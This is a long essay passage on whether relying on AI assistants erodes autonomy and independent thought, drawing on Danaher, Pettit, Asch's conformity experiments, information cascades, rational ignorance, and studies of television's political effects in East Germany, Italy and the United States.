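The American writer Nicholas Carr had already objected to Whitehead's idea in *The Glass Cage* (2014). He thought that people who rely on machines may lose the ability to think the important thoughts they were saving themselves for. Part of his evidence was an experiment in which Christof van Nimwegen and colleagues gave people a puzzle about getting missionaries and cannibals across a river. Some used software that showed which moves the rules allowed. They were faster at first, but the people without this help later made fewer wrong moves, and eight months afterwards they better remembered how to solve the puzzle.

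Danaher accepted that people probably get worse at what they stop doing. He argued that this is a general reason to avoid assistants only if the damage spreads beyond the delegated task, or if it destroys an ability so valuable that life would be much worse without it. He gave the example of his bank's software, which sorts his spending into categories and suggests ways to save. He no longer keeps track of his spending in his head and is sure he is losing the knack, but he saves more money each month. He had always found the task boring and had failed at it several times.

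Danaher's budgeting example works because he cared only about the results. He contrasted budgeting with kinds of thinking that people value for their own sake, which for him included reading philosophy. His rule was to avoid AI help when a task is valuable in itself, the loss of ability is likely to be widespread, and the practical benefits are slight. He also advised people to keep up a skill if they run a high risk of losing access to the assistant, though he thought total disconnection was rare.

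This is a good answer to the claim that all delegation makes people degenerate. It is less reassuring about an assistant that one person consults about her money, health, children and vote. Those decisions all depend on her judgment, and if she lost it, the damage would be as widespread as Carr feared. Only experiments can show whether relying on such an assistant causes that loss.

Danaher also considered three conditions for autonomy from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. A person must understand the reasons for her choice, have an adequate range of worthwhile options, and be free from coercion and manipulation. Someone who always follows the single recommendation she is given without understanding it may fail the first condition, although she may have a sensible reason for trusting the source. Danaher thought assistants could improve people's options, because someone facing thousands of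 films may choose better from a shortlist that suits her tastes.

Manipulation worried Danaher most. An assistant can keep adjusting the options on the screen until the user picks what the company that runs it wants, which the legal scholar Karen Yeung calls "hypernudging". Danaher pointed out that the Church shaped the choices of ordinary Europeans for centuries, and that when a few well-known companies control a technology, the public can more easily find out whom to blame. Neither point is very reassuring, because few defenders of autonomy would accept medieval Europe as their standard, and people can blame a company only for manipulation that somebody has noticed. A user can't tell from a shortlist of films, for example, that the assistant left one off.

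He added that people already do a lot without conscious thought. If a man says "I love you" back to his partner by reflex, he has given it no more thought than if an app had sent the words, so anyone who objects only to the app has to explain the difference. William Bauer and Veljko Dubljević try to explain it in *AI Assistants and the Paradox of Internal Automaticity* (2019), arguing that automatic processes inside a person are essential to her sense of autonomy, while those outside her are not. Driving is a plausible example. A driver's habits come from her own practice, and she can work on them if a passenger complains, but she has much less influence over how a company trains its assistant.

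### Attention and options

Whitehead's advice to save thought for decisive moments depends only on time being limited. A man who spends Sunday evening comparing electricity tariffs cannot spend it deciding whether to move closer to his mother. The advice does not require that willpower runs down with use. Psychologists once thought they had strong evidence for that idea, but when 23 laboratories repeated one of the experiments in 2016, they found almost no effect.

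Delegation may most help people who have the least attention to spare. Danaher cites the economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the psychologist Eldar Shafir, who argued that people who are short of money focus on it so much that they have less mental capacity for anything else. By Danaher's account, the deficit in one study was up to 15 IQ points. An assistant that handled forms and deadlines could give them some of that capacity back. The size of the benefit is uncertain, because O'Donnell and colleagues repeated twenty studies of scarcity in 2021 and found that some findings held up well while others clearly failed.

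For many people with disabilities, the worry about lost skills does not arise. A man blind from birth who photographs his gas bill for an AI assistant to read aloud has no skill in reading print to lose. If he used to show his bills to a neighbour, he gains privacy as well as time. Otto has a disability too, and it would be cruel to take away his notebook so that he could practise remembering. The independent living movement, which disabled activists built in California in the 1960s and 1970s, defined independence as control over one's own life, not as doing everything unaided. By that standard, a woman who decides when to get up and has a carer dress her is more independent than one who dresses herself at an hour chosen by her care home.

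People with little schooling can gain in a similar way. Suppose a tenant who left school at fourteen receives a letter full of legal terms that gives her two weeks to object to a rent increase. An AI assistant explains the letter and helps her reply. Without that help, she would probably have missed the deadline and would certainly not have studied housing law. But the people who gain most from delegating a task are often the least able to check the result, and she is less likely than a lawyer to notice if the assistant has the law wrong.

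### Navigating by stars and by satellite

Sharma and colleagues reach their verdict on GPS and the stars by arguing that losing a skill is disempowering only if someone needs it to perceive the world accurately, judge what matters to her or act on her values. They apply the same standard to deference, so a child who defers to her parents, or an adult who chooses to defer to someone else, is not necessarily disempowered.

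The principle easily separates small losses, such as forgetting how to spell "accommodation", from large ones, such as no longer being able to tell when a friend is lying. Writing is harder to classify. A clerk who types up minutes may lose little by delegating it, but a person who works out her opinions by writing them down may need it to judge anything complicated. So no list of tasks that are safe to delegate will suit everybody.

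Another difficulty is that people can come to depend on a system they don't control, as happened with GPS. Until May 2000, the United States government deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate than the military one, and a sailor who relied on it could do nothing about that. In 2015 the US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars, which it had dropped in the late 1990s, partly because of worries about attacks on satellite systems. Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment by what happens to a person in a given situation, so a sailor who knows exactly where she is counts as empowered, even if she would be lost an hour after the signal failed.

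### Contented users, dependent users and wasted hours

On an endorsement account of autonomy, a person who is glad on reflection to delegate has lost no autonomy. But her gladness may be an adaptive preference, one that has adjusted to fit what is available. A woman who has spent three years asking an assistant how to answer difficult messages may find her own drafts clumsy and decide that she never liked writing them. Favourable ratings do not settle whether users' autonomy is intact, because Sharma and colleagues found that users gave above-average ratings to conversations with more potential for disempowerment. They add that this could reflect a real desire to defer.

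Defenders can reply that all preferences adapt to circumstances, often harmlessly, as when people who grow up by the sea come to like fish. A critic therefore needs a way to identify harmful adaptation that doesn't depend on her own disapproval of the result. One way is to ask whether the person would still delegate if doing the task herself were a realistic choice. If the woman writes her own messages for a month, until they no longer seem clumsy, and then goes back to the assistant, her endorsement is strong evidence that her preference is not a harmful adaptation. A student who has never written without an assistant cannot make that comparison, so her contentment is weaker evidence. Danaher argues that nobody else can overrule a person's judgment that a choice has made her happy. That may be true, but people can be happy without being autonomous, like the citizens of Huxley's *Brave New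 World*.

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit gives a reason to worry even about delegation that a person sincerely and wisely endorses. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argued that a slave with a kind master is unfree even if the master never interferes, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. Pettit calls this unchecked power *domination*. On his view, a person who cannot manage without an AI assistant depends on the goodwill of the company that runs it, however well the company treats her. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed several older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o. After many users protested, it restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. Pettit's objection would still apply, since restoring the model was also the company's decision.

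But everyone depends on other people for food, electricity and medicine, and Pettit does not recommend self-sufficiency. He wants people to be able to control and contest the power that others have over them, chiefly through law. Competition can also limit this power. A ship can now use European, Russian or Chinese satellites as well as American ones, so the US government has much less power over it than in 1999. Similarly, a person is less exposed if she can move her records to a rival assistant or run a freely available model on her own computer. Competition protects her less if she cannot transfer the information her assistant has stored about her over the years, and it does not help much if every supplier has the same reason to steer her.

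Another weakness of Whitehead's argument is that people may not spend the time they save on anything more important. The sociologist Joann Vanek reported in 1974 that American housewives without paid jobs did about 52 hours of housework a week in the 1920s and about 55 in the 1960s, despite the spread of washing machines and vacuum cleaners. This was partly because standards had risen and people washed their clothes more often. Office workers may have even less say over the time they save, since an employer who learns that a report now takes half as long can ask for twice as many.

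In Vanek's figures, women with paid jobs did only about half as much housework as women without them, so rising standards did not absorb everyone's time equally. Defenders can also point out that autonomy does not require people to use their time well. A woman who saves an hour and spends it napping has still governed herself, if a nap is what she wanted. This is enough to defend the claim that delegation leaves autonomy intact. To show that delegation enlarges autonomy, defenders need evidence that people gain options they care about and that these people, not their employers, decide how to use the saved time.

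### A test for acceptable delegation

Taken together, the arguments and objections suggest that handing a task to an AI assistant is acceptable if it meets three conditions:

1. The person would endorse the arrangement on reflection, knowing what she gives up and what else she could do.
2. She can check the result.
3. She can take the task back, either to do it herself or to give it to someone else.

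The tenant with the rent increase could check the draft without redoing the work, by showing it to a free advice centre or by asking which rule the assistant relied on and looking it up. How much she should check depends on how much harm a mistake could do. She will notice a bad film recommendation for herself and lose two hours, but she may lose her home if the assistant gets the deadline wrong.

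Taking the task back has to include giving it to someone else. Otherwise the blind man with the gas bill would fail the test, because he cannot read the bill himself, even though he can go back to his neighbour or switch to another app. The condition is stricter for decisions that nobody else can properly make, because the person must be able to make them herself. Someone who can no longer work out what she values without the assistant would fail.

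The test suits tasks that involve judgment. A pacemaker fails it, because the patient can neither check every heartbeat nor take over the work, yet the device clearly does not reduce her autonomy. Danaher's budgeting software passes easily, since he is glad to have it, can compare its figures with his bank statement and could go back to a spreadsheet. An agent that answers a woman's friends on her behalf is a harder case. She may be glad of the help and read every message it sends, but if after two years her friends are attached to jokes and confidences that were never hers, she cannot simply resume the friendships where the agent left off.

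## The argument that conformity and self-interest already make independent thought scarce

Some writers argue that most people have always taken most of their opinions from those around them, because disagreement is unpleasant and working things out takes more effort than it is worth. They doubt that people had plenty of independent judgment before AI assistants existed, which critics and defenders of delegation both tend to assume. If these writers are right, comfort is not the main reason independent thought is uncommon.

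### Custom and majority opinion

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill made the best-known case for this view in the third chapter of *On Liberty* (1859). He thought people of every class in England lived as if a hostile censor were watching them. They asked what people of their rank and income usually did, rather than what would suit their own character. In his view, it never occurred to them to want anything but what was customary, so they had no secret wishes that they were afraid to act on.

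Mill agreed that independent thought takes practice. He compared the mental powers to muscles, which improve only with use, and wrote that a man who lets others choose his plan of life needs no ability except ape-like imitation. But he blamed the lack of practice more on public opinion than on ease. He even counted education, along with trade and better communications, among the causes of uniformity, because education gives everybody the same stock of facts and feelings. He would probably not have expected free knowledge to produce independent minds by itself.

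Tocqueville, whom Mill admired, had made a similar complaint about the United States. In the first volume of *Democracy in America* (1835), he wrote that the majority there had moral as well as legal power, because people assumed that many heads were wiser than one. He said he knew of no country with less independence of mind. EDSITEment's *Tocqueville* (2018), a guide for teachers, warns that students may find such statements extreme, since he even thought freedom of mind was more at risk in America than in Europe under the Inquisition. He reasoned that a king can punish what people do but has little hold over what they think. In America, he wrote, an author who offended the majority kept his life and property but lost his career and his friends, while those who agreed with him said nothing.

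That explanation depends on fear, but in the second volume Tocqueville added one based on trust. People who regard each other as equals see no reason to defer to any one neighbour, but their equality also makes it hard for them to believe that most of their neighbours are wrong. Tocqueville also noticed that Americans read hardly any philosophy, yet nearly all of them reasoned by the same unstated rules, including the rule that people should rely on their own judgment.

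Neither writer supported the claim with measurements. Tocqueville thought the lack of free thought explained why America had no great writers, but within twenty years the country had Emerson, Thoreau and Melville. All three criticised conformity, however, so they may have agreed with him about other Americans.

### What Asch's experiments found

Solomon Asch (1956), in *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, tested how people respond when a majority contradicts what they can plainly see. He put each of 123 male students in a group, usually of seven to nine, and asked everyone to say aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The others were working with Asch, and on 12 of the 18 rounds they all chose the same wrong line, which was 0.75 to 1.75 inches too long or too short. The real participant sat next to last, so he heard nearly everyone else first. Students facing a majority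 made mistakes 36.8 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent for a separate group of 37 who wrote their answers down privately.

In Asch's experiment, 63.2 per cent of the answers were correct, and Asch himself concluded that the lines influenced the students more than the majority did. Yet people often cite the result as proof that most of us will deny what we see to fit in. Of the 123 students, 29 never gave in and only six gave in every time, so 76 per cent conformed at least once and 95 per cent defied the group at least once. Jarrett (2015), in *Textbook coverage of this classic social psychology study has become increasingly biased*, describes the psychologist Richard Griggs's review of 20 introductory textbooks. Fourteen gave the percentage of answers that followed the majority, one gave the larger percentage that did not, and none mentioned the 95 per cent.

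The answers also don't reliably show what the students thought. In a 1955 article for *Scientific American*, Asch reported that some who gave in had decided that the group must be right, while others did not want to spoil his results. Many suspected that the majority were just following the first speaker, but went along anyway. Some who held out had come to believe that the majority was correct but felt obliged to report what they saw.

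Asch found that one opponent had little effect, two produced errors 13.6 per cent of the time and three produced 31.8 per cent, but larger majorities added little. The pressure to conform depended heavily on unanimity. If one other person gave the right answer, errors fell to a quarter of their usual level, and even a dissenter who was more wrong than the majority cut them to 9 per cent. If independent thought is already scarce, losing the few people who speak up could do more harm than their numbers suggest, because they can free many others to do the same.

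Later researchers have mostly confirmed the effect, though often at a lower level. In *Culture and Conformity* (1996), Bond and Smith combined 133 studies from 17 countries and found that conformity was higher in countries with more collectivist values and had declined in the United States since the 1950s. Americans became much richer and more comfortable over those decades, so the decline is evidence against comfort being a major cause of conformity, but it is weak evidence because so much else changed.

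The sociologists Franzen and Mader, in *The power of social influence* (2023), repeated Asch's experiment in Switzerland with 202 students in the final analysis, most of them women. Participants gave wrong answers 33 per cent of the time when the group did, and 25 per cent of the time when each correct answer earned them one Swiss franc. Bond and Smith also found an average of 25 per cent in 44 close repetitions of Asch's design.

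Franzen and Mader then asked each student five yes-or-no questions about politics, after everyone else in the group had given the same answer. When the group said that trade unions should have more power, 72 per cent of the students said so too, compared with 29 per cent who said so when the group said they should not. The average gap over the five questions was 38 percentage points. If every student either repeated the group's answer or gave their own, about 38 per cent must have repeated it. But the students may rarely have thought about these broad questions, and nobody checked whether they still held the same opinions the next day.

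Paying people to be right does not always make them more independent. Franzen and Mader describe an experiment in which Robert Baron and colleagues asked 90 people to identify figures they had seen, after two other people had given wrong answers. The chance to win $20 roughly halved conformity, to 15 per cent, when the task was easy, but increased it when the task was hard. The most likely explanation is that people who very much want to be right but cannot see the figures clearly treat other people's answers as evidence, which is often sensible.

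### How sensible people can all copy a mistake

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that an information cascade can lead a whole population to the wrong choice even if nobody fears disapproval and everyone reasons well.

Suppose farmers decide one after another whether to plant a new kind of maize, which is equally likely to be better or worse than the old one. Each has done a small test at home that points to the right choice with probability p > 1/2. Each can see what earlier farmers chose but not their test results.

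The first farmer does what his test suggests, so the second can infer his result from his choice. If her own result agrees, she makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the evidence is evenly balanced and she tosses a coin. When the first two choices agree, the third farmer copies them even if his own test points the other way. He knows that the first farmer's test supported that choice and that the second farmer's probably did, and together they outweigh his. If p is 0.7, he then has about a 57 per cent chance of being right if he copies, and 43 per cent if he trusts his own test.

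The third farmer would have copied regardless of his test result, so the fourth learns nothing about that result from his choice. She is in the same position as he was, so she copies too, as does everyone after her. If the first two farmers disagree, their choices cancel out and the third decides as though he were first.

With p at 0.7, both of the first two tests are wrong 9 per cent of the time. In another 10.5 per cent of cases, the first test is wrong, the second is right, and the coin leads the second farmer to copy the mistake. Together, that makes a 19.5 per cent chance of a wrong cascade after two farmers. They disagree 21 per cent of the time, and the process then starts again with the same chances. The total chance of a wrong cascade is therefore 0.195 × (1 + 0.21 + 0.21² + ...), which comes to 0.195/0.79, or about 25 per cent. For any p, it is:

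[(1 − p)(2 − p)/2] / (1 − p + p²)

A farmer who relied only on her own test would be wrong 30 per cent of the time, so copying helps her a little. But if 101 farmers shared their test results and followed the majority, they would be wrong less than one time in ten thousand, whereas a cascade leaves nearly all of that information unused.

A cascade is also fragile, because a million people may be copying a choice that rests on two tests. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated that when each person's private test is right 75 per cent of the time, society settles on the correct choice 81 per cent of the time. If the public learns the result of one extra test for every thousand people, this rises to 86 per cent, and with ten it rises to 98 per cent. They offer as a possible example a village in New Mexico where the share of growers using a high-yield hybrid maize rose from zero in 1945 to 60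 per cent in 1947, then fell to 3 per cent two years later because people disliked the taste. However, villagers who had eaten the maize were judging from experience as well as from their neighbours.

People copy less readily than the model assumes. In *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (2010), the economist Georg Weizsäcker combined data from 13 laboratory experiments of this kind and found that the average participant went against her own information only when the odds that it was wrong were more than two to one. In the example above, the odds that the third farmer's test is wrong are only about 1.3 to one, so many people in his place would trust their own test. They would be wrong slightly more often, but people after them would learn something from their choices.

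A farmer in a cascade may be thinking independently, in the sense that she has weighed her reasons and concluded that the others are probably right. The group has plenty of good reasoning and very little evidence. Telling people to think harder would not help, whereas letting them see each other's test results would. (If many of them took their first hint from the same AI assistant, even shared results might add little.)

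### When learning does not pay

In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), the American economist Anthony Downs gave a reason why people might not look for evidence. Suppose a voter would gain $10,000 if the better party won, and her vote had a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election. Her vote would then be worth $10,000 divided by 10 million, or a tenth of a cent. Even a minute of the time she would spend comparing party programmes is worth more than that, so economists call her ignorance rational.

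This partly resembles the argument about convenience, because people avoid effort in both cases. But Downs's voter has not lost any ability, and she may study a mortgage carefully because she will pay for a mistake herself. Making her life harder would not give her more reason to read about tariffs.

Many people do follow politics closely, as football fans follow a league they cannot influence. The economist Bryan Caplan argues in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007) that enjoyment also affects what they believe. Someone who likes to think that foreigners are to blame for his country's problems loses almost nothing by voting on that belief, even if it is false. Caplan calls this *rational irrationality*, meaning that people indulge in pleasant beliefs when mistakes do them little harm and become more careful when their own money is at stake. The comfort here comes from the belief itself,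 so poor people can enjoy it as easily as rich ones.

His main evidence was a 1996 survey of about 1,500 members of the American public and 250 economists. The public was much more pessimistic about trade and immigration, and the gap remained after he adjusted for differences such as income and political ideology. He argued that ignorance alone would produce random errors that cancel out, while these errors leaned in one direction. This argument is not conclusive, because economists can also share a mistake. People who know little economics may all make the same mistake after seeing the same factory close, even if the belief gives them no pleasure.

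Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan challenged Downs's arithmetic in *Voting as a Rational Choice* (2007), pointing out that an election affects everyone, so a vote may be worth a lot to somebody who cares even slightly about other people. Suppose the better party would bring each of 300 million people a benefit of $100, or $30 billion in total. A 1 in 10 million chance of securing that is worth $3,000. A voter who values a stranger's dollar at one cent of her own would count this as $30, which is 3 million times as much as in the selfish calculation. In a larger country, her vote is less likely to be decisive but would affect more people if it were, so its value to her stays roughly the same.

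This gives her a better reason to vote than to learn, since an evening of reading may not change her choice. It still gives her some reason to learn if she suspects she might be wrong. Caplan accepts that most people vote for what they think is good for the country, but he replies that meaning well does not make their beliefs more accurate, and someone who already feels sure of the answer will see no need to check it.

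### Opinions people keep to themselves

Some people think independently but hide their conclusions, as the economist Timur Kuran described in his book on preference falsification, *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). One of his main examples was the fall of communism in Eastern Europe in 1989. Many citizens who disliked their governments had pretended to support them, so each overestimated how much support the governments had. Once a few people protested safely, joining them seemed less risky, and governments that had looked secure fell within weeks.

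In *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), the economists Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott reported a similar gap in Saudi Arabia. Most of the young married men they surveyed in Riyadh privately thought women should be free to work outside the home, but underestimated how many other men agreed. When the researchers told some of them the true figure, the share who signed their wives up for a job-matching service rose by about nine percentage points.

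Examples like these suggest that independent thought is more common than public opinion makes it look. But Kuran also thought that hiding opinions eventually reduces the number of people who have them. If nobody says what is wrong with a policy, the next generation never hears the objections and has to think of them on its own. Some of its members may end up with no private opinion to hide, like Mill's conformists.

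### Why free knowledge is not enough

Free access to information saves people the work of finding it, but they still have to weigh it, and they can still be penalised for disagreeing with others. Before the internet, a person who wanted to check a politician's claim about crime might have spent an afternoon at a library. Now she can find the official figures in a minute. But she still has to work out whether the police changed how they record offences and whether the politician chose an unusual starting year. If she concludes that her friends are wrong, she also has to decide whether to tell them.

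In Downs's example, even the minute the voter spent finding the figures is worth more to her than her vote. This helps explain why independent thought can remain uncommon even where information is easy to find, and why giving students in Beijing free access to uncensored news had little effect by itself.

An AI assistant could also reduce the effort. It can explain how the crime figures were collected and give the best argument against her view, and she can ask it naive questions without embarrassment. It can do much less about how her friends react. Whether its help leads her to think more or simply to accept its conclusion is a factual question.

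### How many people think independently

There is no accepted measure of how many people think independently, so any estimate depends as much on the chosen cutoff as on the facts. In Asch's experiment, 24 per cent of the students were independent if that means never giving in, but 95 per cent were if it means resisting at least once.

Resistance to a majority is also a narrow test of independence, because it concerns what people say in public about a particular question. Asch noted that measuring independence in general would require observing people in many settings with different kinds of majority. A woman who gives in to strangers over the length of a line may be stubborn about her religion. Franzen and Mader found that intelligence, self-esteem and the need for approval had no clear relation to conformity in their whole sample. Only openness to experience was clearly related to it, and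 they measured openness with only two questions.

Another common proxy for independent thought is a questionnaire on *need for cognition*, which the psychologists John Cacioppo and Richard Petty introduced in 1982. It asks people how much they enjoy effortful thinking. Some respondents will exaggerate, and a person can enjoy thinking but use it only to defend what her family taught her. The scores also have no natural cutoff for counting someone as an independent thinker.

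Surveys of political knowledge avoid the problem of self-description by asking factual questions, such as which party controls the legislature. But their scores don't measure independent thought, since someone who takes every opinion from a party may know all the answers, and someone who cannot name a minister may have thought hard about whether her town needs a new school. In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (2006), the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge found that more knowledgeable participants were often more biased in how they treated arguments against their own side.

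A better approach is to vary the reasons for a policy and the people who support it separately, and see which affects opinion more. The psychologist Geoffrey Cohen did this in *Party over Policy* (2003). He showed American students either a generous or a strict welfare plan. Without party labels, liberals preferred the generous plan and conservatives the strict one. When he told them which party supported the plan, they mostly followed their own party, even if the plan went against their usual views. They said the content had persuaded them.

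That is closer to borrowed opinion than anything Asch measured. But the political scientist John Bullock found in *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (2011) that when people received a fuller description of a policy, its content usually affected their views at least as much as the party's position did. The same voter may think for herself about a policy she understands and follow her party on one she does not. If so, the share of independent thinkers depends partly on the question and on how much people know about it, so a population has no single share that AI could raise or lower.

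### When deferring is reasonable

Accepting other people's opinions is not always a failure of independent thought. Even Tocqueville wrote that the greatest philosopher believes a million things on other people's word. Someone who insisted on checking everything for herself would never get beyond a few subjects. John Hardwig pointed out in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that this applies to experts too. His example was a physics paper with 99 authors, probably none of whom could have produced it alone. If each had refused to believe what she could not verify, nobody would have known the result.

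In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman discussed how a beginner can find reasons to trust one expert over another. She can look at how experts answer each other's objections, what they stand to gain, how often they have been right before, and what other experts think of them. These checks take much less effort than learning the field, so they suit Downs's busy voter. They are also easy to get wrong, since a confident speaker may seem to have answered an objection when he has only changed the subject.

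Goldman added that the number of people who agree with an expert does not matter if they would have agreed with him whatever he said. The same problem arises in a cascade, where the millionth farmer to plant the maize adds nothing to the evidence for it. A patient deciding whether to have an operation has much more reason to trust ten doctors who each examined her than ten who all read the same colleague's note.

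## Whether comfort and entertainment make citizens politically passive

The argument about comfort depends on whether security and easy pleasures make people withdraw from public life. Researchers cannot randomly assign half of a country to live in comfort and compare it with the other half. The closest tests come from television, because hills and the slow rollout of transmitters left some towns without channels that similar towns could watch.

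### West German television in East Germany

In the 1980s, most East Germans could watch West German television, but people in much of the Dresden district could not, because they were too far from the transmitters and hills blocked the signal. Kern and Hainmueller (2009), in *Opium for the Masses*, used a survey from an East German youth research institute. The institute surveyed 3,564 people, with an average age of 23, between November 1988 and February 1989, less than a year before the Berlin Wall fell. In the Dresden district, 64 per cent said they never watched West German television, compared with 2 per cent in the seven other districts.

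Kern and Hainmueller compared Dresden with other districts, because comparing viewers with non-viewers would mislead if people who disliked the government were keener to watch. In its simplest form, their method divides the difference in average support for the regime between Dresden and the other districts by the difference in the share of people who watched. If support were 0.13 points higher outside Dresden and the share of viewers 62 percentage points higher, for example, the estimated effect of watching would be 0.13/0.62, or about 0.2 points. This works only if Dresden did not differ in some other way that affected people's politics. On housing, health care, pollution and the results of the 1946 elections, it looked much like the other districts.

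Kern and Hainmueller found that watching West German television made East Germans more supportive of the communist regime. After adjusting for age, parents' jobs and other characteristics, they estimated that it raised agreement with three statements, such as "I feel closely attached to East Germany", by about 0.19 to 0.26 points on a four-point scale. It also raised satisfaction with leisure by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale. They concluded that West German entertainment had made life under communism more bearable. Alternatively, news about crime and unemployment may have put viewers off capitalism. Viewers felt slightly less attached to West Germany, but that difference could have been due to chance.

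Applications to emigrate are better evidence than a survey, because applicants risked their jobs and sometimes prosecution. Within the Dresden district, counties that could not receive West German television averaged 6.03 new applications per 1,000 residents a year between 1985 and 1988, while counties with at least partial reception averaged 2.82, though this comparison covers only 16 areas. Across East Germany, the pattern is less clear. Dresden had the highest rate in 1988, at 16.4 per 1,000. But East Berlin had 11.8 and Schwerin 2.4, even though people in both could watch West German television, so something other than television evidently mattered a great deal.

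Another weakness of the study is that people in Dresden knew what they were missing. Residents of areas with poor reception complained to the authorities about it. The results may therefore partly show that people resent going without a pleasure the rest of the country enjoys, rather than that the pleasure pacifies those who have it. The survey also left out older people.

Contentment also did not save the regime, which collapsed within a year of the survey. Crabtree, Darmofal and Kern, in *How did West German TV affect East German protests*, found no evidence that West German television played an important part in mobilising the protesters, though many people had expected Western broadcasts to help bring the regime down. Their finding does not show that television held protest back. News and entertainment may also have had opposite effects. In a doctoral dissertation that used the same differences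 in reception, Hartmann found that West German reporting on pollution could make East Germans more concerned about it and affected how likely they were to be active in environmental groups.

### Berlusconi's channels in Italy

*The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2019) separates entertainment from news more cleanly because it studies Silvio Berlusconi's Mediaset channels, which spread across Italy during the 1980s and carried no news programmes until 1991. Light entertainment filled 63 per cent of their airtime and films another 27 per cent, whereas the state broadcaster gave more than half of its time to news and education. About half the population could receive Mediaset well in 1985, and nearly everyone could by the end of 1990.

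To avoid comparing cities with remote villages, the researchers calculated how strong each municipality's signal would have been without mountains or other obstacles. They then compared nearby places that would have had similar reception if not for the terrain between them and the transmitter. In their 2018 draft, Durante and colleagues estimated that a one-standard-deviation stronger signal in 1985 raised the vote for Berlusconi's party, Forza Italia, by 0.85 percentage points in 1994, its first election. The effect lasted until 2008 and had disappeared by the 2013 election, when the Five Star Movement, a new populist party with different policies, won about half a point more in the same places.

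The estimated effect on turnout was slightly positive in all six elections from 1994 to 2013, though only the last estimate, about half a percentage point, was clearly different from zero. If passivity means not voting, these results count against the claim that comfort makes citizens passive.

Evidence from Italy gives some support to the idea that entertainment makes citizens passive, if passivity means losing interest in politics. A 2017 draft by Durante and colleagues reports that among people who were under ten in 1985, a one-standard-deviation stronger television signal made them 12.8 percentage points less likely as adults to say they were interested in politics, and 10 points less likely to belong to a voluntary association. They also did worse on tests of numeracy and, less certainly, literacy. People who had been between 10 and 24 showed none of these effects. Durante and colleagues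 suggest that television took up time that children would otherwise have spent reading or with other people. If so, childhood habits matter more than whether adults are comfortable, and the Italian evidence gives little support to Tocqueville's picture of grown citizens gradually giving up their will.

Older viewers changed their votes for another reason. Those aged 55 or over in 1985 showed no clear loss of interest in politics, but they had started watching Mediaset for its entertainment and kept watching when it introduced news programmes, which favoured Berlusconi. A stronger early signal made them 16.6 percentage points more likely to rely on Mediaset for news.

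The study measures the signal that reached a town, not what people watched, and the survey's age groups are fairly small, so some of the differences between them may be chance. Researchers also disagree about what the programmes did. *The Cultural (Even More Than Political) Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Angelucci and De Sio, 2023) argues that entertainment left a mainly cultural legacy and that broadcasters should represent a wider range of values in their entertainment programmes. On that reading, viewers absorbed a view of the world from the programmes, which could happen whether or not they were comfortable.

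### Choosing entertainment over news in the United States

When most Americans had only three main television networks, all three broadcast the news at about the same time in the early evening. People who turned on the television to relax at that hour learned some politics whether they cared about it or not, but cable later let them watch a film instead.

The political scientist Markus Prior studied how greater media choice affected political knowledge and voting in *News vs. Entertainment* (2005) and his book *Post-Broadcast Democracy* (2007). He asked people which kinds of programme they preferred, and compared those with and without cable or internet access. Among people who liked news, those with more choice knew more about politics and were more likely to vote, while the reverse was true among people who preferred entertainment. The main result was a wider gap between the two groups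 in knowledge and turnout, rather than a general decline.

Prior's comparison is weaker evidence than the Italian one because people choose whether to pay for cable, so households that buy it may differ in many ways from those that don't. But any explanation based on those differences must also explain why cable was associated with more knowledge in one group and less in the other.

Television reached different American cities in different years, which let the economist Matthew Gentzkow measure its effect on voting in *Television and Voter Turnout* (2006). He found that its arrival reduced turnout, and estimated that it accounted for between a quarter and a half of the decline since the 1950s. People also read fewer newspapers and knew less about politics. The drop in turnout was largest in midterm congressional elections, which newspapers covered in detail and television barely covered.

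This pattern suggests that people voted less because they had heard less about the candidates. If entertainment had simply made them less willing to take part, the drop in turnout would probably not have been concentrated in the elections that television ignored. Entertainment can therefore reduce political participation without making people content to be ruled. A lack of information is also easier to fix than a lack of will, because showing people some news may be enough.

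### Free access to news in Beijing

Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested whether people want political information that is easy to get. According to their 2018 draft, they randomly divided 1,800 university students in Beijing into groups and gave some of them 18 months of free access to tools for getting round China's internet censorship. For four months, they also encouraged some of the students with the tools to visit Western news sites, partly with modest incentives.

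Access alone had very little effect. Chen and Yang found that nearly half of the students who received only the tools never used them, and almost none of the rest spent any time on blocked news sites. Cost could not have been the main obstacle before the experiment, since similar tools were free or cost up to $25 a month.

Encouragement changed this, and the change lasted after the incentives stopped. By the end, about 23 per cent of the newly exposed students were paying for uncensored access themselves. The encouraged students knew more about censored events, trusted the government less and were more likely to want changes to Chinese institutions. Chen and Yang ranked all the students on these measures combined and found that access with encouragement moved the median student from the 47th percentile to the 55th. More of the encouraged students planned to go to graduate school abroad, but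 they were no more likely to protest.

If the students had been too comfortable to care, they would presumably have gone back to their old habits when the incentives ended. Fear is also a poor explanation for those habits, since reading foreign news was as risky after the incentives as before. Chen and Yang think the students had underestimated how useful the information was because they had never seen much of it. If so, their ignorance was not quite the rational kind Downs described.

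The experiment shows that a lack of demand for political information is weak evidence that people would not value it. It does not test the effect of comfort, because it did not vary how pleasant the students' lives were. Its subjects were also young and well educated, and the rest of the population may be harder to interest.

### Whether security makes people want more freedom

A large body of survey research suggests that material comfort tends to make citizens more politically demanding. In *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy* (2005), the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel argued that people who have to worry about food and safety put order and survival first. Once they feel secure, they care more about choosing how to live, and they demand a say in how they are governed.

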